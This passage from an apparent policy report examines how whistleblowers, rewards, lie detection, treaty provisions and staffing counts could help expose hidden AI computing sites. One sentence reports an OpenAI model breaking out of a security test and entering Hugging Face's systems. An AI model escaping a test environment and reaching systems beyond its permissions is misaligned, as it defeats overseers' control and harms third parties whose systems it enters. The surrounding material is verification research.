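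Interviews under an agreement would fall somewhere in between. "Do you know of any undeclared chips?" is a fairly specific question, but inspectors would be asking it of a large group in which nearly everyone was innocent. Suppose 5 of 5,000 researchers work on a secret project, and a test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag four of the five, along with about 500 honest people. The National Research Council expected an even worse ratio of false alarms to spies found in American laboratories, where spies are very rare. A test strict enough to catch most of them would wrongly implicate hundreds or perhaps thousands of employees for each spy it found. A more lenient test would raise fewer false alarms but miss most of the guilty.

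An inspectorate might tolerate more false alarms than an employer, since a failed polygraph test could lead to a second interview instead of the end of a career. Scher suggests that even an unreliable signal could usefully prompt further investigation. People who lie and pass are a bigger worry. The National Research Council warned that officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax other precautions. A government whose well-trained staff had all passed could present the results as proof that it was complying.

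Newer methods look better, at least in the laboratory. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, cites an AI system from 2025 that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy by analysing tiny facial movements, gaze direction and head position. Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA officer, expects it to do worse in the field. That is likely, because people who lie in experiments have little to lose. Even if the system kept its 98% accuracy for both liars and honest people, it would flag about 100 innocent researchers in the example above, along with the five guilty ones.

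Scher includes research on better lie detection among the options, because it would make interviews and politicians' public statements more credible. An honest government could benefit a great deal from this. In 2003, Iraq's scientists mostly told the truth about their country's weapons but had no way to prove it.

Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detection would make interviews much stronger, but they decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. They are probably right. A government with a working lie detector could ask its employees every month whether they had thought about talking to the inspectors, and the whistleblower programme would collapse. The police could also use it on dissidents.

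### Why states would do the spying

Intelligence agencies can recruit human sources, intercept communications and break into computers. Scher adds that financial records could reveal that someone is renting chips or hiring researchers.

Baker and colleagues would leave intelligence gathering to states. States have spent decades building up their intelligence services, and the IAEA has often depended on them for tips. An international agency with permission to spy would be a new threat to all its members, whereas states already spy on each other. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on countries with strong ones. If the United States and China were both parties, for instance, a smaller country could trust each to watch the other out of self-interest. This argument is persuasive while the two remain rivals, but it gives a smaller country little protection if they quietly decide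 to tolerate each other's violations, or if one of them overlooks an ally's site.

Under Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each party would also use its own national technical means, and the others would be forbidden to interfere with those means or deliberately hide things from them. An office within the agreement's technical body would collect whatever the parties chose to share. The treaty would not require states to spy, because Scher and colleagues think the danger of superintelligence already gives every state enough reason to do so.

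Under the same article, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it received, unfiltered. That is hard to reconcile with the technical body's duty to keep informants' identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. If a Chinese engineer told it about a hidden site in China, it would presumably remove the engineer's name and send the report to the Chinese government, which might still be able to identify the engineer from the details. The engineer might be safer reporting directly to the United States, which the draft also allows, but Chinese officials would find it easier to call that espionage.

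### Spying when machines are watching

AI could make it much easier for a state to watch the few people who know about a secret project. Security services have long been able to collect more video than anyone could review. Mulligan expects AI to search it and detect, for example, that an engineer passed a bench a week after a foreign intelligence officer did. AI could also flag an encounter in the street as a possible handover and identify the other person by their face.

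People drop paper cups in every city every day, and Mulligan doubts that any surveillance system could tell which one has a memory card inside. But a security service could check every cup that a known intelligence officer drops, so keeping officers' true jobs secret will matter more. Surveillance cameras would also make it harder for a volunteer to approach a foreign embassy. This is another argument for a building that everyone has to visit, since the visit itself reveals nothing.

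AI also makes it easier for informants to invent secrets, as Curveball did without it. An informant can give a language model the names of colleagues, an organisation chart and their own past reports, and get back plausible new reports with matching fake photographs and documents.

Mulligan nevertheless argues that human sources will become more important. As AI makes it cheap for everyone to intercept communications and analyse satellite images, states will increasingly gain an advantage from information those methods can't reach, such as leaders' intentions or files on computers with no network connection. If a state hides its real phone calls among ten times as many fakes, an insider may know which are real. Some people who work on AI are also uneasy about it, so they may be willing to talk for reasons that have little to do with money or patriotism.

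These are sensible arguments, though a former CIA officer might be expected to make them. They also concern the value of one more good source, which Mulligan points out can rise even as AI systems replace people with access to secrets and so shrink the total supply of human intelligence. A single excellent source may be very valuable to an intelligence agency, but a verifier needs a good chance of hearing about any large hidden project, so it can't depend on sources who are valuable because they are rare.

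### What the proposals offer an informant

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts whistleblowers among national technical means, alongside satellites and customs data, because a state can use them without another state's permission. A state can indeed offer foreigners money, legal help and a secure channel on its own. But Wasil and colleagues accept that a determined government might stop its people from making contact, so they propose regular interviews in person, an idea they credit to Baker. Those interviews do need the other state's permission. Without them, a whistleblower programme aimed at a hostile state is not very different from ordinary spying.

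Article X assumes that governments will cooperate, and it offers informants much more. It would protect anyone, including contractors, suppliers and public officials, who in good faith gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It would also protect relatives and close associates who help or are at risk. Retaliation would be a violation, and non-disclosure agreements, like those American officials have signed about data centres, could not stop anyone from reporting violations. Governments would offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Scher and colleagues point out that informants have no such protection under the NPT or the IAEA's rules.

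Much of this resembles what Clark and Sohn wanted for disarmament, but governments have shown that they can take people in. The drafters cite a 1949 American law that lets the CIA bring up to 100 defectors a year into the country with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Getting a family out is harder, because a state that is hiding a data centre has a strong reason to stop them from leaving, whatever it promised in the treaty.

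The draft doesn't promise informants money. Scher and colleagues say states could add rewards, but that this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

These programmes are also meant to deter cheating. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that an international whistleblower programme could make cheating less attractive by making discovery more likely. It could deter cheating even if nobody ever used it, as long as governments believed that somebody might.

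Scher's catalogue lists 28 mechanisms for a harder task, checking a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Only eight target covert projects. Most of the others apply to organisations and chips that inspectors already know about, or are meant to stop dangerous software and knowledge from spreading. Among the eight, whistleblowers have the highest priority and sting operations the lowest.

In a sting, officials would pretend to recruit for a secret project and see which researchers accepted, or which chip owners agreed to rent or sell to them. Police already use stings against drug dealers and terrorists. Stings could also hamper real recruitment, because any offer might be a trap. But they would mostly help a government police its own citizens. A government recruiting for its own secret project can show researchers that the offer is genuine, and it would treat a foreign agency's sting on its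 territory as espionage.

Scher also suggests having five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign attestations that their organisation is neither doing nor planning any restricted research. American law similarly requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and they can go to prison for lying. Attestations would be cheap, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent violator. They might still help with a less disciplined one, because some people who are prepared to keep quiet would refuse to sign a lie. They would not help with undeclared organisations, whose employees would not be asked to sign.

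Another easy measure is for national leaders to announce that working on a secret project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. Scher cites as a precedent a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. An official accused of disloyalty for reporting a violation could then say that they were following orders, a better defence than Ossietzky had.

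### From a tip to an inspection

Inspectors still have to visit a site to find out whether a tip is true. Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would decide whether to send them. It could ask for more information, drop the matter or approve a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The accused state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, other parties could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

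The Council would decide by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled this procedure on the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and the accused state can't legally refuse the inspection. However, Scher notes that no state has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows whether a great power would obey.

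Consensus also gives the accused state a warning. The state would hear about the suspicion in the Council before the 24 hours began, or even earlier, because the technical body has to share what it receives. Moving 10,000 H100s would still be difficult, since they fill 1,250 servers at the usual eight per server. But 100 H100s need only 13 servers, which a few people could load into a van. Security officials could also use the time to look for the informant. Getting the informant and their family abroad before telling the Council would be safer, although their disappearance might also warn the state, as Hussein Kamel's did.

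If a state won't cooperate, Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that it has something to hide, as nuclear inspectors do. This is harder to apply to computing, because a state may have honest reasons to keep a rival out of a military data centre. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States could drop the matter, impose sanctions or, as a last resort under Article XII of the draft, sabotage or attack the site. It might have to choose on the word of one informant, as it did with Curveball, but this time without inspectors who could check the informant's claims on site.

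## Do legal protection and rewards bring insiders forward?

Rewards seem to bring insiders forward when a company commits fraud and the government can share the fine with whoever reported it. They are harder to use against a hidden data centre, which may never produce a fine. Most legal protection covers only people who report illegal acts, and keeping a data centre secret is usually legal.

### How the SEC pays for tips

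The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs the best-known reward programme. Congress created the programme in 2010, after the financial crisis, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out its terms. Someone who volunteers original information gets 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects if the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million. If several people qualify, they share that amount. Awards come from a fund of penalties paid by earlier offenders.

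The SEC normally pays the full 30% if that comes to no more than $5 million and the informant did nothing wrong. It pays less to people who took part in the fraud or waited too long to report it, and in the year to September 2025 it cut eight awards because of delay. Reducing rewards for delay would also suit hidden computing, since insiders in secret weapons programmes often took ten years or more to come forward.

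In the same year the SEC received about 27,000 tips and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. These figures don't give a success rate, because most awards are for tips from earlier years. China was among the top five foreign sources of tips. So some people there are willing to write to an American agency, though reporting investor fraud is presumably much safer than reporting a secret government site.

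The payments vary a lot, and someone deciding whether to risk a career would want more certainty. Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), a law firm's commentary, compares the $60 million with $255 million the year before. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the following three months. By August 2026 the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, but the same outlet adds that the agency was still approving smaller awards than in previous years.

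### Do rewards work?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2010 paper by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees had exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

One study of corporate fraud compared healthcare with other industries to see whether money mattered. Healthcare companies often sell to the government, and the False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those elsewhere, but healthcare staff may simply see more of the fraud around them. The study also covers only frauds that somebody found. Of the employee whistleblowers whom the study could identify, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure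 or had their duties changed significantly after coming forward.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos ran a better test in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using differences in financial incentives created by appeals courts' rulings on the False Claims Act. Where the incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. Those shares should have fallen if the extra money had mostly attracted opportunists.

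Protection may attract more false reports than money does. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested protection in a laboratory game. Some players were employees who could accuse their employer, and others were prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. When employees could get protection just by saying they believed something was wrong, they made more true and more false accusations, partly because an accusation could shield an underperforming employee from dismissal. The false accusations made prosecutors less willing to investigate, so employers had less to fear. Requiring some factual support for an accusation reduced the problem.

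A technician who has seen a hall of servers could easily meet that requirement just by giving an address for someone to check, but an engineer who believes that programs are suffering would find it much harder.

A few people can also flood a system with tips without any encouragement from a hostile government. About 12,000 of the SEC's 27,000 tips came from two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five claimants that year. It still paid 48 people, so a well-staffed agency can evidently cope with two such senders, but a new inspectorate with a few dozen staff might find it harder.

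Rotblat's worry that rewards could replace moral motives also has some support. In a 2010 study, *The Incentives Matrix*, the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked about 2,000 American employees how they would react to wrongdoing at work under various combinations of rewards, duties and protections. When people found the conduct morally offensive, offering them money could be unnecessary or even counterproductive. The cases were imagined, so the answers are weaker evidence of behaviour than the lawsuits are. The findings suggest offering either a large reward or none, since a small one may put off people who would have reported for free.

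### When there is no fine to share

Under the SEC's formula, informants are paid only if money is collected from the offender. In one case in its latest report, an informant explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved the staff a lot of time. The SEC paid the informant nothing because it had not collected any money when it issued its final order.

Fines on hidden computing projects could often go uncollected. A start-up that has spent everything on chips may have no money left to pay one, and someone secretly running digital minds may never have had any revenue. If a foreign state owns the site, nobody can make that state pay.

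One solution is to pay informants a share of the value of the chips they expose. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, so a hidden site with 10,000 would contain chips worth roughly $300 million. An informant who received 10% would get about $30 million. But the authorities would have to seize and sell the chips first, which is realistic only if the government that controls the territory wants to help.

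If there is no fine to fund a reward, the verifier would have to pay from its own budget, as the government does in Szilard's story about the million-dollar informant. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme already works this way, offering fixed sums for information on terrorism and foreign cyberattacks whether or not anyone collects a fine. A few rewards of $10 million would be cheap for states that are seriously worried about a secret data centre.

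However, the studies of fraud don't show how people would respond to such an offer from a foreign power, because the employees in those studies were risking their careers, not prison or their relatives' safety.

### A reward for reporting smuggled chips

The closest thing to a reward for exposing hidden computing is the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill on chip smuggling that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects for export violations. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, says the bill copies the SEC's whistleblower programme, which has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. IAPS expects the new programme to pay for itself too.

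Insiders could be especially useful here because export cases often depend on what a company knew. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. The Commerce Department's export bureau is also reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that the company knew. An outsider can find a chip in the wrong country but can't easily prove that a sales manager expected it to end up there. In one case Lawfare describes, a research firm took apart a chip from the Chinese company Huawei and concluded that the chip maker TSMC had apparently made it. TSMC then reported the violation, but millions of chips had already gone to China.

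The bill would let almost anyone report, including people who aren't American citizens. They could report anonymously, though the Commerce Department could require a name before paying. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to update the informant at least every 90 days. To discourage false reports, it would pay only for information given under penalty of perjury, and it could ban anyone who repeatedly sent reports that weren't credible. An employer who punished an informant would have to reinstate them, pay double their lost wages and cover their legal costs.

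The rewards could be large. Civil fines for export violations can reach twice the value of the deal. If the government fined a smuggler $20 million over a $10 million shipment and collected all of it, the informant's reward would be between $2 million and $6 million. But under the bill, Commerce "may" pay informants, whereas the SEC has to pay anyone who qualifies.

The bill also generally denies rewards to company officers and auditors who learn of a violation through compliance checks. They could still claim one if they had told the company at least 120 days earlier, or if they reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation. The 120-day wait could be far too long. In the Super Micro case, large shipments allegedly went to China within a few weeks, so a compliance employee who reported the problem internally and then waited would have been too late to stop them.

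The bill isn't law as of early December 2026. The Senate passed it unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* dates the passage to 20 May and shows no progress in the House since 21 May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version in April by 43 votes to 1, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Hardly anyone in Congress seems to object to the idea, but both versions will lapse if the House doesn't act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

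The bill's supporters might also attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed three chip proposals that senators expected to include in the defence bill, and this bill wasn't one of them.

The government can catch smugglers without paying informants. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say in a joint statement on Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the missing chips, that Commerce noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. Nvidia didn't put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list until June 2025. The departments also say that export penalties are 18 times their level under the previous administration. If that continues, there will be much more money to share with informants.

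### Dangerous but legal

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared weren't yet regulated.

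Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. This put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on it. The owner of a hidden project could similarly give shares to everyone who knows about it on condition that they stay silent, so a reward would have to compete with the value of those shares. Electricians and technicians rarely have shares, so a modest reward should be more likely to persuade them.

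The letter's main complaint still holds. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in its AI may have no clear duty to tell anyone unless the behaviour leads to something like a data breach or a loss for investors. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. It is unclear whether American law would have protected that employee.

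A hidden data centre falls into the same gap. As the American land deals showed, companies can legally keep such projects quiet. Until a law requires owners to declare their chips, someone who reports an undeclared data centre isn't reporting a violation.

### The laws so far

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was an early attempt to close this gap. It protects certain staff who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a danger, even if nobody has broken a law. But the danger must be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects staff who report that a developer has violated SB 53.

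The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to the law for reducing the number of people who qualify and weakening safeguards. The people most likely to know about a hidden building, such as its electricians and purchasing staff, don't work on AI risk. California's general labour law does protect other employees, but only when they reasonably believe that somebody has broken a law or regulation.

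The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, a standard that already applies to federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues think the bill is the strongest of the current proposals, and note that courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill.

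That amendment has an uncertain future. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reports that the House passed its version of the defence bill in July by only 216 votes to 212. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Congress was still negotiating in mid-November, with a final text due in December.

At least two rival proposals would also protect whistleblowers. One is the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft. Three members of the House proposed the other in October 2026, and it would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any workplace under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026). The FTC enforces consumer protection law and can act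 against a company that lies about the safety of its AI. Its jurisdiction covers most private businesses, so this bill could cover a data centre operator or a cooling contractor that a law about AI companies would not.

New York already protects employees in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to come forward. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) describes the state as actively soliciting complaints about companies that may be skirting its laws. Such an invitation costs the state very little and tells potential informants where to write, which many of them probably don't know.

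The European Union (EU) has the broadest definition of who can be a whistleblower. Its 2019 directive protects employees, the self-employed, and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and that it breaches one of the EU laws the directive lists. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, joins that list in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool that lets people report violations anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with officials afterwards.

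But the directive still covers only breaches of law, and the AI Act mostly regulates systems that companies sell or use in Europe. The Act exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes. The EU doesn't pay informants either.

### A technician finds a hall of servers

Suppose a chiller repair firm sends one of its technicians to an ordinary-looking warehouse, where the technician finds 1,250 AI servers, enough for 10,000 H100s. The site appears in no public record, and the technician doesn't know who owns the servers or what they are running. The table applies each law or bill to this case.

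| Law or bill | Who would take the report? | Would it protect the technician? | Could it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC programme | The SEC, if the owner is deceiving investors | Probably, if the technician reasonably suspects securities fraud | Yes, 10–30% of what the SEC collects |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act (not yet law) | The Commerce Department, if someone exported the chips illegally | Yes | Yes, 10–30% of the fine collected |
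| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general or a federal authority | No, because the technician doesn't assess AI risks for a frontier developer | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager | Perhaps, under the version that covers contractors, if the danger is specific enough | No |
| New York labour law | A public body, usually after telling the employer | Only if the report concerns the technician's own employer | No |
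| EU rules | A national authority or the AI Office | Yes, with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law | No |

If the owner bought the chips legally and is only keeping the project secret, the technician has almost no protection under any of these laws. A room full of servers isn't in itself a specific danger, and the technician can't see what they are computing. The European rules clearly cover a contractor's staff, but even they require a suspected breach.

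Working for a contractor causes another problem. New York's law protects an employee who discloses what "the employer" is doing, but the technician's employer is the repair firm, which only repaired a chiller. The owner of the hall might not need to retaliate openly. It could ask the firm to send someone else next time, and the firm, not wanting to lose a customer, might give the technician less work.

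If the chips are smuggled and the hall is in, say, Malaysia, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would help a lot more. The technician wouldn't have to be American to report to the US government, and could become rich if it collected a large fine. But the bill protects people by letting them sue in an American court, which is little use against a Malaysian repair firm that has no business in the United States.

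An agreement that limits computing would change the legal position most, if governments wrote it into national law. An undeclared hall of this size would then be illegal in itself, so the technician wouldn't have to prove that it was dangerous, and ordinary laws that protect people who report illegal acts could apply. Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also explicitly cover contractors and suppliers. For a limit on chips, such an agreement would largely close the gap that the Right to Warn letter described. The gap would remain for digital minds until lawmakers decided what an owner may not do to them.

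None of this would help much if the technician's own government owned the hall. In the United States the site would probably be classified, and telling a foreign inspector or a newspaper about it could be a crime. The lawful course would be to complain to an inspector general (a government agency's internal watchdog) or to the intelligence committees in Congress. They can act on a complaint, but some of them may have approved the project. Existing law gives many federal contractors' staff some protection, and a bill to expand it, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, was on the House's list for 30 November 2026, according to Newsroom America. But even if the technician obeyed every rule, the other parties would not hear about the hall unless an agreement required the government to let its citizens speak to outside inspectors, as Clark and Sohn wanted in the 1950s.

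## How many people does it take to build and run a large computing facility?

Thousands of people build a large AI data centre, but only a few hundred work there once it is running. A hidden site would probably be much smaller. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents might take 100 to 200 people to build and 10 to 20 to run. By late 2026, automation had changed the work of programmers and AI researchers much more than the work of electricians and technicians.

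### Making and buying the chips

Many people help to make AI chips, but hardly any of them could expose a hidden data centre. Scher lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC among the few companies that make cutting-edge chips. TSMC alone employs around 100,000 people, who have no reason to know where a particular chip will end up. An owner can buy standard chips without telling any of the people who made them about the project.

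An owner who wants a special chip, such as one with its monitoring features secretly disabled, has to involve the manufacturer. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Several layers of managers have to approve it, software enforces the approvals, and engineers test the finished chips for anomalies.

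Buying and moving chips takes far fewer people than building and running a large computing facility. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors initially charged only three men, though the alleged scheme also needed a front company, at least one other broker and people to repack the boxes. But the people who repack boxes don't need to know where the chips are going.

### Building the site

Some of the best figures on construction come from the first campus of Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres for OpenAI. The campus, in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 gigawatts and cover 4 million square feet, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Oracle puts the work at some 8,000 people and 20 million hours, figures cited in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow 2026), an investigation of safety at the site. That is about 2,500 hours each, or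 a little over a year of full-time work. Around 6,000 people were on site at one time, according to the trade publication Construction Owners.

Other large projects in Texas need similar numbers of workers. Data Center Workers, a recruiter's website, lists more than 5,000 construction workers at a second Stargate campus in nearby Shackelford County, though recruiters have an incentive to make work sound plentiful. Microsoft estimated that its new data centres in the state would need at least 2,892 workers at the peak and 11.8 million hours of labour in total, according to Gizmodo.

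Abilene's 20 million construction hours come to about 17,000 per megawatt. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, would take about 170,000 hours, or roughly 80 people working full-time for a year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip and data centre industries, estimates that electricians account for 30–40% of construction hours. More than 80 people would see the site because different trades come and go, and a reasonable guess is 100 to 200. A small site would take more hours per megawatt than Abilene, but converting an existing building could save a lot of work.

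Better chips also reduce the construction work needed. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, the Shackelford campus should hold about 3.6 million H100-equivalents and draw 1,400 megawatts. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 39 megawatts, whereas Teague and colleagues estimated about 150 megawatts for the same number of actual H100s. If construction work is proportional to power, the number of people needed for a given amount of computing has fallen by almost three-quarters.

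The total number of construction workers is still rising, because companies use the better chips to do more computing. SemiAnalysis expects a shortage of electricians in the United States starting in 2027. But a violator who needs only a fixed amount of computing can use the better chips to build a smaller site with fewer workers. For a hidden project, the number of people per unit of computing is therefore more informative than the number the industry employs.

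### Server rooms from a factory

Amazon is trying to reduce on-site work by having factories build its server rooms in large sections, with the racks, cabling, lighting and fire systems already installed. Shopifreaks' *Amazon's internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026) reports that, according to internal documents obtained by Business Insider, this would save up to 50,000 hours of electricians' work per data centre and cut the time needed before the servers are in place from about 15 weeks to two or three. The Times of India's *Amazon plans to do an 'impossible' in data centers* reports that, without this change, one data hall takes up to 80,000 hours.

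If both figures refer to the same thing, more than 60% of the work would move off site. They may not, since Longport's *SemiAnalysis*, a summary of the research firm's findings, gives a similar saving for each module. The figures are also projections Amazon made before the system was ready, and they cover only the server rooms, not the foundations or the cooling plant.

Building with modules moves much of the work to a factory instead of eliminating it. SemiAnalysis estimates that modules shorten construction by about 36% but cut the cost per megawatt by only about 8%, according to Longport's summary. Moving the work still helps someone hide a site, because factory workers may never learn where the modules go, whereas an electrician on site knows the address. The factory's sales and delivery staff would also know it, unless a front company collected the modules.

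### Power, cooling and daily operation

Abilene needs far fewer people once construction is over. The developers guaranteed only 57 jobs at one site there. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports that Crusoe, one of the developers, expected more than 100, including technicians, maintenance workers and gas turbine operators. A later estimate from Construction Owners is about 300 permanent jobs, or one for every 20 construction workers on the campus. According to Data Center Dynamics, Oracle had openings at Abilene for at least 35 technicians, three site leads and a physical security manager.

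Job figures can leave out people who are in the building every day. Gizmodo reports that Microsoft employed 325 people across all its data centres in Texas. Advisor Perspectives reports that the company expected to have 791, including contractors, by the end of 2026, though part of the difference must be due to growth. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* estimates that a single facility can run with a few dozen employees, and notes that the guards, cleaners and gardeners may work for subcontractors.

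A small site needs more staff for its size than a large one. A 10-megawatt site would probably need 10 to 20 people. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, and most owners would want both a guard and a technician on duty, plus a manager and cover for holidays. If Abilene has 300 permanent workers, it has one for every four megawatts, a ratio that would give a 10-megawatt site only two or three.

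Power and cooling add few permanent staff but involve outsiders. A utility that connects a 10-megawatt customer will normally ask what the power is for. An owner with private gas turbines can avoid that question, but still needs fuel deliveries and someone who can service the turbines. Large chillers are also specialised, so their manufacturer or a repair firm will probably have to visit.

### Can a data centre run without people?

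Microsoft has tested running servers without hands-on maintenance. In 2018 its Project Natick team sealed 855 servers in a steel tube filled with dry nitrogen and sank it off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Nobody touched the servers for two years. Six of them failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a similar group on land, according to Computing's *Microsoft quietly shelved underwater datacentre project*.

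The servers underwater failed at about an eighth of the rate of those on land. So few failed that the true advantage could plausibly be anything from threefold to more than twentyfold. Microsoft thinks the main reasons were that nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and that nobody was there to bump into the equipment. Operators of a data centre run this way would switch off the few servers that failed early and replace the whole set about every five years.

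An owner could presumably get some of the same benefits by filling a sealed room on land with nitrogen. But these were ordinary cloud servers, which can mostly work independently. When thousands of chips train one AI model together, a single fault can interrupt all of them, as happened about every three hours during Meta's Llama 3 training run. If an owner instead runs many separate copies of a finished program, a fault stops only the copies on the broken machine. So a site that runs large numbers of digital minds might go without technicians for longer than one that trains new models.

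Natick also needed a lot of outside help. The French company Naval Group and one of its subsidiaries built the tube, and a Scottish firm, Green Marine, helped to sink and retrieve it. Each operation took a full day. Microsoft has since abandoned underwater data centres and is doing more research on robots. The head of its data centre operations said the company was "very cognisant that we need people".

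Nvidia and SpaceX are planning to put AI computers in orbit, where technicians could not easily reach them. Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, reports that Nvidia has redesigned its latest AI platform for satellites. Each system has 72 chips, and the first should launch in 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*. If these systems work, they will be good evidence that AI chips can run for years without repairs. They would be a poor way to hide a computing project, because other countries track rocket launches and satellites.

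Robots could do some repairs on the ground, but they are still being trialled. Meta has been testing two-armed robots on network cables at its data centre in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. The robots are slower than human technicians and work under supervision, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems. The head of one robotics company said there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

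According to TechRepublic, one unnamed Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot might eventually take over up to 80% of the work in some roles. That estimate is the source for the headline of TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, which suggests that robots could replace up to 80% of the human workload. Meta's spokesperson told reporters that the industry needs "more workers, not fewer". Both could be right, since Meta might halve the technicians per building and still hire more because it is putting up so many buildings.

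Microsoft's researchers have got further with the difficult task of handling connectors. *CRAFT*, a page about the company's robotics team, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a network switch for Nvidia's GB200 systems. Many data centre repairs consist of reseating connectors, so a reliable version would be very useful to someone trying to keep people out of a data centre. But the team still describes fully automated data centres as a vision for the future.

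### Writing and running the software

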